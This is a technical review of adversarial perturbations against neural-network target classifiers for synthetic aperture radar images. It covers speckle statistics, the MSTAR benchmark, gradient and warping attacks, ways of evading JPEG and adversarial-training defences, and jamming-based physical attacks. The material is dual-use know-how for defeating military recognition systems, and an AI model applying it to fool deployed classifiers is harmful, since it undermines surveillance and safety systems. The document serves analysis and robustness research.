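# Adversarial perturbations in synthetic aperture radar images: speckle, phase and complex-valued data

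## How a radar image is formed, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. It sends out microwave pulses, records their echoes along the flight path and combines them, so that a small antenna achieves the resolution of a very long one. Because the radar supplies its own illumination and microwaves pass through cloud, it works day and night in almost any weather. Its uses range from disaster assessment to military reconnaissance. They include automatic target recognition, in which a program, now usually a deep neural network, classifies a vehicle, ship or aircraft in the image.

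An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually small, computed to make such a network choose the wrong class. The methods for computing it come from work on photographs, where researchers assume that a small enough change to each pixel is invisible. That assumption fits radar images poorly. Interference among echoes covers them with a coarse grain called speckle, which is stronger where the scene is brighter, and every pixel starts out as a complex number, with a phase that a photograph lacks. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) describe the earliest attacks on SAR classifiers as direct transfers from photography, and argue that a radar perturbation must also be something a radar could pick up.

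### A pixel as a sum of echoes

The receiver measures the returning wave in two channels a quarter of a cycle apart, so after processing, each pixel holds a complex number z = x + iy. Its magnitude |z| is the amplitude A, its intensity is I = A², and its angle is the phase. The array of these numbers is the complex image.

One pixel gathers the echoes from a small patch of ground, the resolution cell. On a meadow the cell contains a great many stalks, stones and clods, and the radar cannot separate them. It records their sum,

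z = a₁e^(iφ₁) + a₂e^(iφ₂) + … + a_N e^(iφ_N),

where a is the strength of one echo and φ its phase. The echoes add as complex numbers, so two equal ones can give anything from double the amplitude to nothing at all. Which of these happens depends on tiny differences in distance. The wave travels out and back, so moving a stone half a wavelength further away turns the phase of its echo through a full circle. In the data behind most of the experiments on this subject the wavelength is about 3 cm and the resolution cell about 30 cm across. A shift of 1.5 cm is enough, then, and the phases within one cell are for practical purposes random, spread evenly over the circle and unrelated to the strengths of the echoes.

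The real and imaginary parts of z are sums of many terms, a·cos φ and a·sin φ respectively, each with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, both sums are approximately Gaussian if no single term dominates. They are uncorrelated and have equal variance R/2, where R is the average intensity that this kind of ground returns (its reflectivity). Two independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance have no preferred direction in the complex plane, so the phase is uniform and carries no information about R. The intensity has an exponential distribution, with probability e^(−t/R) of exceeding a value t. The amplitude A, the square root of the intensity, has a Rayleigh distribution with density (2A/R)·e^(−A²/R).

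The exponential distribution is very wide, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Even on a perfectly uniform meadow, one pixel in ten has less than about a tenth of the average intensity, and one in twenty has more than three times the average. This variation, called speckle, comes from the arrangement of scatterers within each cell, so a second flight along exactly the same path over undisturbed ground would produce the same pattern. Engineers often call speckle noise, but it does not come from the receiver, and a stronger transmitter does not reduce it.

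### The multiplicative model and its constants

Since R only sets the scale of the exponential distribution, the observed intensity splits into a product, I = R × S, in which S is a random speckle factor with mean one. This is the multiplicative model. Deledalle, Denis and colleagues (2017), in *MuLoG, or How to apply Gaussian denoisers to multi-channel SAR speckle reduction?*, state it together with the case in which a processor has averaged several independent intensity images of the same ground. The number of images averaged is the number of looks, L. The average of L exponential variables has a gamma distribution, with density

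p(I) = L^L · I^(L−1) · e^(−LI/R) / (Γ(L) · R^L),

mean R and variance R²/L. With L = 1 the formula reduces to the exponential. Averaging costs resolution, and it also destroys the phase, since it acts on intensities. A complex image of the ordinary kind is thus a single-look image, with speckle at full strength.

The useful summary of each law is its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

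| Quantity | Distribution | Mean | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, one look | exponential | R | 1 |
| Amplitude, one look | Rayleigh | 0.89 √R | 0.52 |
| Intensity, L looks | gamma | R | 1/√L |
| Amplitude, L = 4 | square root of gamma | 0.97 √R | 0.25 |

Speckle has different constants in intensity and amplitude, and papers sometimes confuse the two. *Self-Supervised Score-Based Despeckling for SAR Imagery via Log-Domain Transformation* (Heo, 2026) gives the gamma law for intensity in its introduction, then applies it to data that its method section calls amplitude. For single-look data, this mistake roughly doubles the apparent strength of the speckle, from 0.52 to 1. Anyone who bases a perturbation limit on "the size of speckle" therefore has to say whether they mean intensity or amplitude.

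Another mistake is to apply the speckle model to an observed image and treat the result as a realistic second view of the same ground. *SARMAE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to undo speckle by treating each observed pixel as the true reflectivity and drawing a noisier value around it from a gamma distribution. This works well for training because the input only needs to be worse than the original. But if the observed intensity already carries one exponential factor, multiplying it by another raises the relative spread from 1 to √3 (about 1.73), which no single-look image of uniform ground would show. A realistic redraw needs an estimate of the reflectivity R with the original speckle removed.

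Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log I = log R + log S, so speckle becomes additive and its spread no longer depends on the brightness of the scene. Radar engineers use decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the intensity. For one look, the variance of the natural logarithm of S is π²/6, so its standard deviation is 1.28, or about 5.6 dB. With four looks, the standard deviation falls to 2.3 dB. A step of 5.6 dB multiplies the intensity by 3.6 and the amplitude by 1.9. The same number of decibels describes both, because 20·log₁₀A equals 10·log₁₀I, and this removes the confusion between the two constants. A ratio bound, which limits the quotient of the changed and original pixel values, becomes a limit on their difference in decibels.

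After the logarithm, speckle still has a mean below zero (by 2.5 dB for one look) and a lopsided distribution with a long tail towards dark values. Deledalle and colleagues observe that dark stains often remain when a denoiser treats this speckle as Gaussian. In *SAR Despeckling via Region-Aware Sparse Representation and Statistical Noise Approximation*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add a second transformation after the logarithm to make the distribution closer to Gaussian, as Heo later does. Hu and colleagues concede that such transformations only approximate a Gaussian.

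### Why vehicles do not obey the speckle laws

Everything so far assumes that no echo dominates its cell, which is not true for a vehicle. Where two or three metal plates meet at right angles, they reflect the wave straight back to the radar, and the small region around the corner returns far more energy than anything near it. Radar engineers call this region a scattering centre. Peng and colleagues use a standard approximation that treats a vehicle's whole echo as the sum of the responses of a limited number of these centres.

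If a cell contains one steady echo whose intensity is a hundred times the average of the random clutter around it, the amplitude of the sum follows a Rice distribution, and its relative spread drops from 52 per cent to about 7. The phase settles within about four degrees of the echo's phase, whereas on grass it would be uniform. Such a pixel has hardly any speckle, so a change that would pass for speckle on the grass next to it would be far outside the range of chance variation. Deledalle and colleagues treat the amplitude as the only informative part of a single complex image. The uniform phase of even ground supports this for grass, but the argument does not apply to a strong echo such as the corner of a turret.

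Finer resolution has the same effect, since a smaller cell holds fewer scatterers. *Regression Model for Speckled Data with Extremely Variability* (2024) states that intensity seldom follows a gamma distribution where the cell is small relative to the target, as in urban areas. This seems clearly to apply to a 30 cm cell on a vehicle several metres long. Departures in the other direction occur where the reflectivity itself varies from place to place, as in rough vegetation. That variation adds to the speckle and raises the relative spread of single-look intensity above 1. The textbook constants describe even ground, whereas a vehicle image consists of a bright object, the shadow behind it and a background that is only roughly even.

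Bright centres also depend on the viewing angle. Most surfaces scatter daylight in all directions, but flat metal reflects microwaves much like a mirror, so a change of a few degrees can make one centre disappear and another appear.

### MSTAR, and the path of one image to the classifier

Most of the experiments use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images from flights in the 1990s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released it. Sandia National Laboratories' airborne radar imaged ten types of vehicle from all sides at a resolution of one foot (about 0.3 m). The ten are two tanks, four armoured carriers, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard experiment, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers train a network on 2,747 images taken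 at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal) and test it on 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees.

This is an easy test because two degrees make little difference to the view, and each class has the same individual vehicle, by serial number, in both sets. The eight networks that Peng and colleagues trained reached between 96.3 and 98.1 per cent accuracy, and one version of the SARMAE network later reached 99.6 per cent with only 30 per cent of the training data. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call performance on MSTAR saturated. They add that most of the public images come from one location, so a network can learn to associate a class with its background, and that more than half of the studies in the field still depend on the collection. Their replacement has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene, and methods that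 did well on the older sets had trouble with its changes of scene and viewing angle. A high attack success rate on MSTAR may therefore partly measure how fragile the learned associations between class and background are.

In a 128-by-128-pixel MSTAR image of a tank, the brightest pixel might lie at a corner of the hull and have amplitude 4 in arbitrary units, while a pixel of grass might have the complex value −0.03 + 0.04i.

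The first step, called detection, keeps the amplitude and discards the phase. The grass pixel becomes 0.05. The second step divides the image by its maximum so that all values lie between 0 and 1. The corner is now 1 and the grass 0.0125, so a fixed addition that is negligible at the corner could be much larger than the grass value. Because the maximum sets the scale, a single new reflection brighter than everything else would darken the entire vehicle. The third step cuts out the central 88 by 88 pixels (7,744 numbers), which cover roughly 15 by 18 metres, mostly grass and shadow. The network takes these numbers as input in the same way as a greyscale photograph. A network that receives only amplitude or intensity is an amplitude classifier.

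Some laboratories prepare the pixel values in other ways. Kreucher (2023), in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, notes that the pixel values of a SAR image typically span four or five powers of ten, and compares six ways of preparing them for more than thirty networks. The networks were trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, which is much harder than the standard test. Plain scaling did badly, which Kreucher attributes to the influence of a few very bright pixels on the weights. Quantisation, which keeps the 400 brightest pixels, rounds them to six levels and sets the rest to zero, did better. Clipping, which reduces extreme values and sets everything more than 64 dB below the maximum to zero, usually helped as well. Quantisation removes any perturbation of the grass that doesn't lift a pixel into the brightest 400, so an attack that works with plain scaling may fail with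 different preprocessing.

Discarding the phase in this chain is a choice. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes the collection of simulated and measured images that Kreucher used, and lists complex files as well as ordinary amplitude images among the collection's products. Complex-valued networks, whose inputs, weights and internal values are all complex numbers, can take these files directly, but researchers disagree about whether the phase helps them recognise a target.

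### Adversarial examples

Let x be the image as the classifier F receives it, and y its true class. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which F(x + δ) ≠ y, where the perturbation δ stays within a set limit. The most common limit is on the L-infinity norm, max|δᵢ| ≤ ε, which means that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Other attacks limit the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, or the L0 count, which is the number of pixels changed. None of these limits depends on how bright a pixel was before the change.

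To find δ, an attacker uses the same machinery that trained the network. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, by adjusting the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the slope of the loss as that pixel grows brighter. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best move under an L-infinity limit would be to change every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

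x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

A small perturbation can change the loss a lot because the effects of many pixel changes add up. If the loss has a slope of 0.05, positive or negative, with respect to each of the 7,744 pixels, and ε is 0.01, changing one pixel by ε moves the loss by 0.0005. When every pixel change has the sign that raises the loss, the total increase is 3.9, enough to reduce the probability of the true class from near certainty to about 2 per cent. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be 0.0005 times the square root of 7,744, or 0.044. Choosing the signs therefore makes a perturbation of the same size 88 times as effective. For this reason, a classifier's accuracy under random grain is not evidence that it will withstand a computed perturbation.

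Real losses are not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each. Whenever a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value or outside the range 0 to 1, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed value. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the limit. Without the random start, it is called the basic iterative method (BIM). At equal ε, iterated attacks usually succeed more often than the single-step attack.

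Both need the gradient, so they need a network to compute it on. An attack computed on the victim network is a white-box attack. An attacker without access to the victim can train a substitute, compute the perturbation there and try it on the victim, which is a transfer attack. It works to the extent that different networks have learned similar dependencies. In the experiments, the attacker often knows more about the victim than this description suggests. For example, Peng and colleagues tried perturbations made on one network against seven others, but all eight had trained on the same MSTAR images. Both kinds of attack are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Peng and colleagues call their version the fooling rate and compute it on 1,000 test images, a hundred per class, that all their networks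 had classified correctly before the attack.

All these procedures assume that the attacker can write numbers directly into the classifier's input. Peng and colleagues separate such digital attacks from physical ones, which must still work after the victim's own radar has formed the image. The two differ greatly for SAR because even a single point on the ground appears in the image as a peak with fainter side lobes spreading over its neighbours, so nothing placed in the scene can alter one pixel alone. Peng and colleagues simulated a processor with imaging parameters they derived from the MSTAR files. It takes 85 by 85 samples of the echo and pads them with zeros to obtain a 128 by 128 image. The image's 16,384 complex pixels therefore depend on only 7,225 independent complex numbers, and an attacker who changes the pixels freely will almost never produce an image that this processor could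 have formed from any echo.

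## Pixel limits borrowed from photographs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made one of the early direct transfers from photography in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based SAR image target recognition*. They described it as still an open question whether adversarial examples existed for SAR target recognition, so they tested three standard attacks on three standard networks using real SAR images, in both white-box and black-box settings (a black-box attacker cannot see inside the network). They concluded that such networks are potentially vulnerable. Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for CNN-Based SAR Image Classification*, also ran optical attacks unchanged. The attacks needed no adapting because the network's input already has the format of a greyscale photograph.

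Later work found the weakness at limits much smaller than concealment requires. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) tests five convolutional networks on MSTAR and on OpenSARShip, a set of ship images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. All six of its white-box attacks come from work on photographs, and its L-infinity limit is 1/255, a single grey level in an 8-bit image. The networks classified clean MSTAR images almost perfectly, but attacks within this limit often misled them, and PGD reached its full effect by 3/255. On the ship images, the two ResNets (a widely used family of networks) fell to their lowest accuracy at 1/255. Larger networks were not reliably more robust. A-ConvNet, a network designed for SAR with 0.39 million parameters, withstood the attacks better than three of the four larger ones.

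In the same study, the networks were then retrained on images attacked with PGD at 1/255, a defence known as adversarial training. On MSTAR, the retrained networks kept 70 to 90 per cent accuracy under the L-infinity attacks at that limit, but at 3/255 the protection had almost vanished. Such a defence holds for roughly the limit used in training, so its usefulness depends on whether that limit suits the data.

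The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what had changed inside the networks. This method traces a network's output back through its layers to estimate how much each input pixel contributed. In their examples, the ordinary networks relied noticeably on background and shadow, while the retrained ones relied more on the strong echoes of the target. The researchers show only a handful of images and warn that not every misclassified image shows a clear difference. Still, the examples are consistent with Liu and colleagues' complaint that a network can learn MSTAR's classes partly from their backgrounds, which is also where a fixed pixel limit gives the attacker the most room.

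### A fixed limit in decibels

Suppose amplitudes run from 0 to 1 and the limit ε on each pixel's change is 0.06, about 15/255. A pixel of clutter (echoes from the ground around a target) with amplitude 0.03 can triple to 0.09, a rise of 9.5 dB. Subtracting 0.06 would make it negative, so the attack's clipping step sets it to zero, which is minus infinity in decibels. A target pixel with amplitude 0.80 can rise only to 0.86, or by 0.6 dB, and fall only to 0.74, or by 0.7 dB.

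Single-look speckle has a standard deviation of 5.6 dB, so a rise of 9.5 dB in one clutter pixel does not look extreme. The problem arises when every pixel changes. Suppose the root-mean-square amplitude of uniform ground, √R, is 0.03. A pixel with an amplitude of at least 0.09 then has at least nine times the mean intensity, which under the exponential law has a probability of e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,100. An unperturbed crop of 7,744 pixels, if it were all grass, would contain about one such pixel.

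FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε. If the slope of the loss is positive at half of the clutter pixels and negative at the other half, the first half all end above 0.06, a level that only 1.8 per cent of untouched pixels reach. In the other half, the 98 per cent that began below 0.06 become exactly zero. The histogram of the attacked clutter then has an enormous spike at zero, almost nothing between zero and 0.06, and the remaining pixels above 0.06. No radar produces such an image of grass, and a program could detect it by counting zeros. PGD changes some pixels by less than ε, so the pattern in its histogram would be less pronounced.

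A smaller ε removes this particular problem. At 1/255, the clutter pixel at 0.03 can rise by 1.1 dB or fall by 1.2 dB. Even grass at 0.0125, the value from the previous section's MSTAR illustration, rises by at most 2.4 dB or falls by at most 3.3 dB. These changes are well within the spread of speckle. If the networks in the 2025 study received images on a similar scale, changes smaller than speckle were enough to mislead them, and the objection to those attacks must concern the pattern of the changes and whether a radar could form it.

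If the clutter inside the target pixel's cell is as strong as the clutter around the vehicle, chance moves that steady pixel's amplitude by only about 0.021 (one standard deviation), so the 0.6 dB change, which is 0.06 in amplitude, is nearly three standard deviations. For the clutter pixel, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the same change in amplitude is just over four. Neither change would pass as ordinary speckle, and they are much closer in this respect than 9.5 dB and 0.6 dB suggest. The change on the target is still hard to detect because nobody knows the right value of a bright pixel in advance, and a few degrees of viewing angle can alter it by far more than 0.6 dB. A ratio bound would remove the attacker's excess freedom on dark ground, but it would allow larger absolute changes on these steady pixels.

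### Invisible on which display?

Even if what matters is whether a person notices a perturbation, rather than its statistics, that test is less clear for SAR images than for photographs. A person looking at a photograph sees roughly the same values that the network receives, but a SAR image has no natural appearance in that sense. *SAR Image Scaling, Dynamic Range, Radiometric Calibration, and Display* (Doerry, 2019) puts the ratio between the brightest echo that an image can hold and its noise floor at well over 100 dB in some scenes. The eye can take in perhaps 30 to 40 dB in one picture, and an 8-bit display offers 48 dB, so someone has to choose how to compress the image's range for viewing.

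Doerry demonstrates several ways of doing this on a single image of a test site in New Mexico. A linear stretch turns every pixel above eight times the median amplitude white. The quarter-power mapping takes the square root of the amplitude, which is the fourth root of the intensity, and a logarithmic mapping compresses the bright end even more. The table applies these formulas to the two example pixels, with a median amplitude of 0.03 and a maximum equal to the largest amplitude the 16-bit file can store. The entries are grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

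| Display mapping | Clutter, 0.03 → 0.09 | Clutter, 0.03 → 0 | Target, 0.80 → 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full range | 8 → 23 | 8 → 0 | 204 → 219 |
| Linear, white at 8 × median | 32 → 96 | 32 → 0 | 255 → 255 |
| Quarter-power, white at 9 × median | 85 → 147 | 85 → 0 | 255 → 255 |
| Logarithmic | 174 → 200 | 174 → 0 | 250 → 252 |

The same attacked file can look clean or ruined depending on the display setting. On the full-range linear display, the clutter changes from one near-black to another, while on the logarithmic display, half of the background turns from light grey to black specks. The change on the target is invisible under the two mappings that already show the target as white. People who work with the data routinely have to adjust these settings. Capella Space's *Scaling GEO Images in QGIS*, a help page from a radar satellite operator, warns customers that the company's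 images may look very dark when first opened in a mapping program and explains how to rescale them.

The analyst may also never look at the classifier's input. The analyst's picture and the 88-by-88 crop are made separately from the same complex image, so an attacker who alters the crop just before it enters the network leaves the analyst's picture unchanged. It then doesn't matter whether a person could see the change, and the attacker only has to evade software that checks the crop. If the attacker alters the radar echoes instead, both pictures change, but the analyst sees the vehicle in its surroundings, probably with a different contrast and at a different size than in the crop.

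Doerry and Bickel (2024) note in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* that quality depends on the task and the observer, and that a human and a program may need different measures of it. Image analysts already use the Radar National Image Interpretability Rating Scale, which grades an image from 0 to 9 by what a trained viewer can make out in it. An attack that left this rating unchanged would be unobtrusive in a sense that matters to an analyst, and that result would be more informative than a small difference in grey levels.

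### Moving the ground instead of brightening it

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, accept that additive attacks on SAR images tend to be conspicuous. They attribute this to the sparse information in the images, which forces an attacker to use stronger perturbations. They also think that networks rely too heavily on the background. Their method, Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW), spatially distorts the image instead of adding a perturbation to its pixel values, and distorts the background more than the target.

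The method divides the image into a grid of three by three cells and places a control point at the centre of each. The middle point stands for the target and the other eight for the background. When the attack displaces these points, a thin-plate spline carries the rest of the image along. This is the smooth function that takes every control point to its new position with as little bending as possible. For the horizontal coordinate it has the form

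g(u, v) = a₁ + a_u·u + a_v·v + Σ wᵢ U(‖Pᵢ − (u, v)‖), with U(r) = r² ln r,

where the first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole image, Pᵢ is the position of control point i, and the weights wᵢ add local bending. A second function of the same form gives the vertical coordinate. The attacker searches over only 18 numbers, two for each control point, where PGD on an 88-by-88 crop has 7,744.

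In each round of the search, the method warps the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the 18 displacements. With so few numbers, a single gradient is noisy, so the method averages the gradients from several warped copies and combines the average with those from earlier rounds. It then moves the control points a step in the resulting direction and brings any point that has gone beyond its limit back within it. The limit for the middle point, r_fg, is tighter than the limit for the others, r_bg.

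The tight limit fixes the position of only one point, so the vehicle's shape can still change. On an 88-by-88 crop, neighbouring control points lie about 29 pixels apart. If the four nearest background points move outwards by 2.9 pixels and the four corner points by 4.1, the spline enlarges the entire image by 10 per cent, including the vehicle, while the middle point stays in place. Moving the background points can also shear the vehicle. Because SRAW can change the target's length and proportions through these points, a high success rate does not by itself show that the networks relied on the background.

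Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on eight networks, six convolutional and two transformers (networks that compare patches of the image with one another). They split MSTAR at random, with three training images for every test image. Since the collection has a few hundred views of each vehicle from all sides, many test images are nearly identical to a training image, and clean accuracy was between 96.2 and 99.7 per cent. SRAW's white-box success rate averaged 78.6 per cent. The next best of the eight rivals, an additive attack called MEFA, averaged 74.1. Much of this lead comes from the two transformers, where SRAW beat the best rival by 5.2 and 6.2 points. On the six convolutional networks, the margin was between 0.5 and 2.6 points.

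The difference grew when the researchers defended one of the networks, a ResNet. Under JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, PGD's success rate fell from 79.1 to 46.2 per cent, while SRAW's fell only from 81.7 to 78.6, as expected of a smooth displacement. Against a network with adversarial training, SRAW still succeeded on 63.0 per cent of the images and the best rival on 50.4. That training had used PGD, so it had covered additive changes but not warps. The 2025 study of five networks also warns that such defences fail against kinds of attack not used in training. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, hardly helped, and three of the nine attacks did slightly better against it than against the undefended network.

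Zhang and colleagues concede that making a radar produce a warped image remains difficult, given the imaging geometry and the way targets scatter. They suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter near the target sends the radar false echoes, might offer a way, but they leave building SRAW into SAR signal formation for later work. *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* passes jamming signals through a simulated imaging chain and reports an average success rate of 90.9 per cent against classifiers on MSTAR. But that attack adds echoes to the scene, while SRAW would also have to remove the grass's existing echoes from their current positions.

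The radar's bandwidth and the length of its flight path set the width of the smallest spot it can form. A warp that squeezes part of the image makes the spots there narrower than the radar's resolution allows, and stretching makes them too wide. SRAW also interpolates amplitudes after the phase has been discarded, whereas a real displacement would change the complex sum in every cell. The additive attacks share this weakness.

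### Three scores for the same images

Zhang and colleagues support their claim that the warp is hard to see with three scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the original and the changed pixels. *3S-Attack* (2025), a paper on photographs, gives the usual definition,

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and a higher score means a smaller change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y by their means μ, their variances σ² and their covariance σ_xy:

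SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)].

Programs normally compute this score in a small window and average it over all positions. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The third score, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), feeds both images through a network trained on photographs and measures how much its internal responses differ, with zero meaning no difference.

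The table gives the results and average success rates for six of the nine attacks. MI-FGSM is an iterated FGSM that carries momentum from step to step. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) searches for the smallest change that succeeds.

| Attack | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 31.24 | 0.457 | 0.380 |
| MI-FGSM | 70.4 | 30.85 | 0.437 | 0.405 |
| PGD | 73.0 | 31.48 | 0.511 | 0.344 |
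| C&W | 69.6 | 29.01 | 0.563 | 0.352 |
| MEFA | 74.1 | 29.76 | 0.489 | 0.398 |
| SRAW | 78.6 | 30.09 | 0.572 | 0.293 |

The attacks rank differently depending on the score. PGD has the best PSNR of the nine attacks. SRAW is fifth by PSNR but has the best SSIM and LPIPS, while MI-FGSM is third by PSNR and last by SSIM. This is probably because a small displacement keeps most of the local pattern, which raises the covariance in the SSIM formula, while adding ε to some dark pixels and subtracting it from their neighbours destroys that pattern with only a modest increase in squared error. Such disagreement is also common outside radar. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine measures for this reason, and adds that an attacker can optimise an image against the measures themselves.

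The PSNR column also indicates how strong the competing attacks were. For FGSM, 31.24 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the limit ε must have been at least 0.027, or about 7/255. In *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, PGD had its full effect at less than half that value. Here, PGD had full access to an undefended network but failed on more than a quarter of the images and did little better than single-step FGSM. The preprocessing may explain the difference, but the competing attacks may also have run below full strength. In that case, the 4.5-point lead would be little evidence of an advantage from warping itself.

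Comparing two unattacked images can show whether the scores are meaningful under speckle. Two single-look amplitude images of the same even ground can have independent speckle if they come from flights on sufficiently different paths. The mean squared difference between them is then twice the variance σ² of a Rayleigh variable, or 0.43·R. Their covariance is zero, so SSIM reduces to about C₂/(2σ² + C₂), with C₂ = 0.0009 in the usual setting.

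| Root-mean-square clutter amplitude | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 42 | 0.93 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.17 |

All three rows describe the same ground with the same statistics, and only the scaling differs. On dark clutter, the constant C₂ is much larger than the variance, so SSIM rates two unrelated speckle patterns as nearly identical. On brighter clutter, two equally genuine images score far worse than any attack in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. At 0.03, replacing every grain of the speckle gives a better PSNR than any of the nine attacks achieved. A score on a SAR image is therefore hard to interpret without the scaling and a baseline of this kind, although comparing attacks on identically scaled images is still somewhat meaningful.

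The thresholds used for photographs do not carry over either. *DSBA* (2026), which plants hidden triggers in photographs, calls its changes virtually imperceptible because SSIM mostly exceeds 0.98 and LPIPS lies between 0.0014 and 0.0281. By that standard, SRAW's changes, with an SSIM of 0.572 and an LPIPS of 0.293, would be highly visible. But SSIM and PSNR relate differently in the two kinds of image. One row of the *DSBA* results has an SSIM of 0.92 at a PSNR of only 23 dB, whereas SRAW has an SSIM of 0.57 at 30 dB. The LPIPS network learned from photographs, in which fine grain is usually a defect, and Zhang and colleagues report no test with human viewers that would link its values to what a radar analyst notices.

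*Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR Based on Joint Misleading and Fidelity Optimization* (Su, Quan and colleagues, 2025) also uses LPIPS to measure "fidelity", though the score contains nothing specific to SAR. The method searches for the best trade-offs between low victim accuracy and low LPIPS. To choose among them, the researchers used an object detector, YOLOv10, to look for the perturbation and took the point at which the detector began to find it. This was at a perturbation factor of 0.031, where LPIPS was 0.407 and the victim's accuracy had fallen to 28.8 per cent. If the factor is a pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual in this family of attacks, it allows a clutter pixel at 0.03 to double, a rise of 6.2 dB.

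Using a program to define what is noticeable at least makes the observer explicit, but the limit depends heavily on which program is chosen. When Su and colleagues replaced YOLOv10 with another detector, DETR, the critical factor rose to 0.033. With Faster R-CNN, an older detector, it rose to 0.045, and the victim's accuracy at that setting was only 12.4 per cent. An attacker facing Faster R-CNN could therefore use a limit almost 50 per cent larger than one facing YOLOv10.

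The equivalent number of looks is a radar measure, defined as the squared mean of the intensity over even ground divided by its variance. It is 1 for ideal single-look speckle and rises when the speckle is smoothed. *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images* (2024) compares it before and after an edit to judge whether the speckle still looks right. It would be a sensible addition to the three scores, but it cannot replace checking the whole distribution. In the FGSM example with ε = 0.06, where half of the clutter is exactly zero, the equivalent number of looks falls only from 1 to about 0.8, even though the average brightness of the clutter rises by more than 6 dB and the histogram has a gap between zero and 0.06.

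## Attacks that redraw the speckle while they search

The pixel-limited attacks in the previous section compute all their gradients on an image with one speckle pattern, so the gradients depend partly on where the bright and dark grains lie. Two networks may react differently to the same grains, and a change that exploits one network's reaction may have no effect on the other. *Positive Weighted Feature Attack* starts from the premise that speckle is a fragile feature that generalises poorly between networks. *SAIPAS* (2025) reviews transfer attacks on SAR classifiers and describes methods that suppress the speckle to disturb more robust features. Another remedy is to keep the speckle but replace its pattern repeatedly during the search.

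### The Speckle-Variant Attack

Peng and colleagues published the Speckle-Variant Attack in 2022. It is an iterative gradient attack that redraws the speckle in each round. The attacker filters the current image to estimate the scene without speckle, multiplies the estimate by a new random pattern, and feeds the result to the substitute network. The gradient from this pass determines the next change to the image. A mask confines the changes to the vehicle.

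In symbols, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

average over S of loss(S × D(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε and δᵢ = 0 outside the target,

where D is the filter and S the fresh speckle. Each round uses a single draw of S, and the average emerges only over many rounds.

Redrawing the speckle at each step should favour changes that transfer. Suppose the attack takes ten steps of ε/10 and uses only the sign of the gradient. A pixel whose gradient has the same sign under every speckle pattern moves by the full ε. If the sign flips at random with the pattern, the steps mostly cancel, and the pixel ends up about a quarter of ε from its starting value on average. The resulting perturbation therefore consists mostly of changes that don't depend on the speckle pattern.

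### TBAA and the Lee filter

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, use the same idea without the mask. Their method, TBAA (transfer-based black-box attack algorithm), builds on MI-FGSM, the iterated attack with momentum. Each of its ten rounds begins with a small trial step in a direction set by earlier gradients. With probability 0.5, the method then filters the image at the trial point and multiplies it by noise from a truncated exponential distribution (an exponential with its upper tail cut off). It computes the gradient, blends it with a running average of earlier ones, and moves each pixel by 0.006 according to the sign of the blend. Finally, it clips every pixel to within 0.06 of its original value, although ten steps of 0.006 cannot exceed that limit.

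The filter is the Lee filter, a standard tool for reducing speckle. It replaces each pixel x with

x̄ + b(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the mean of a small window around the pixel and b is a weight between 0 and 1. Wan and colleagues give only this formula. In a common version of the filter, b = 1 − C_s²/C_x², where C_s is the relative spread that speckle alone would produce and C_x is the relative spread measured in the window. On even grass the two are about equal, so b is close to zero and the filter returns the local mean. Where the window contains a strong echo, C_x is much larger than C_s, so b approaches 1 and the filter leaves the pixel almost unchanged.

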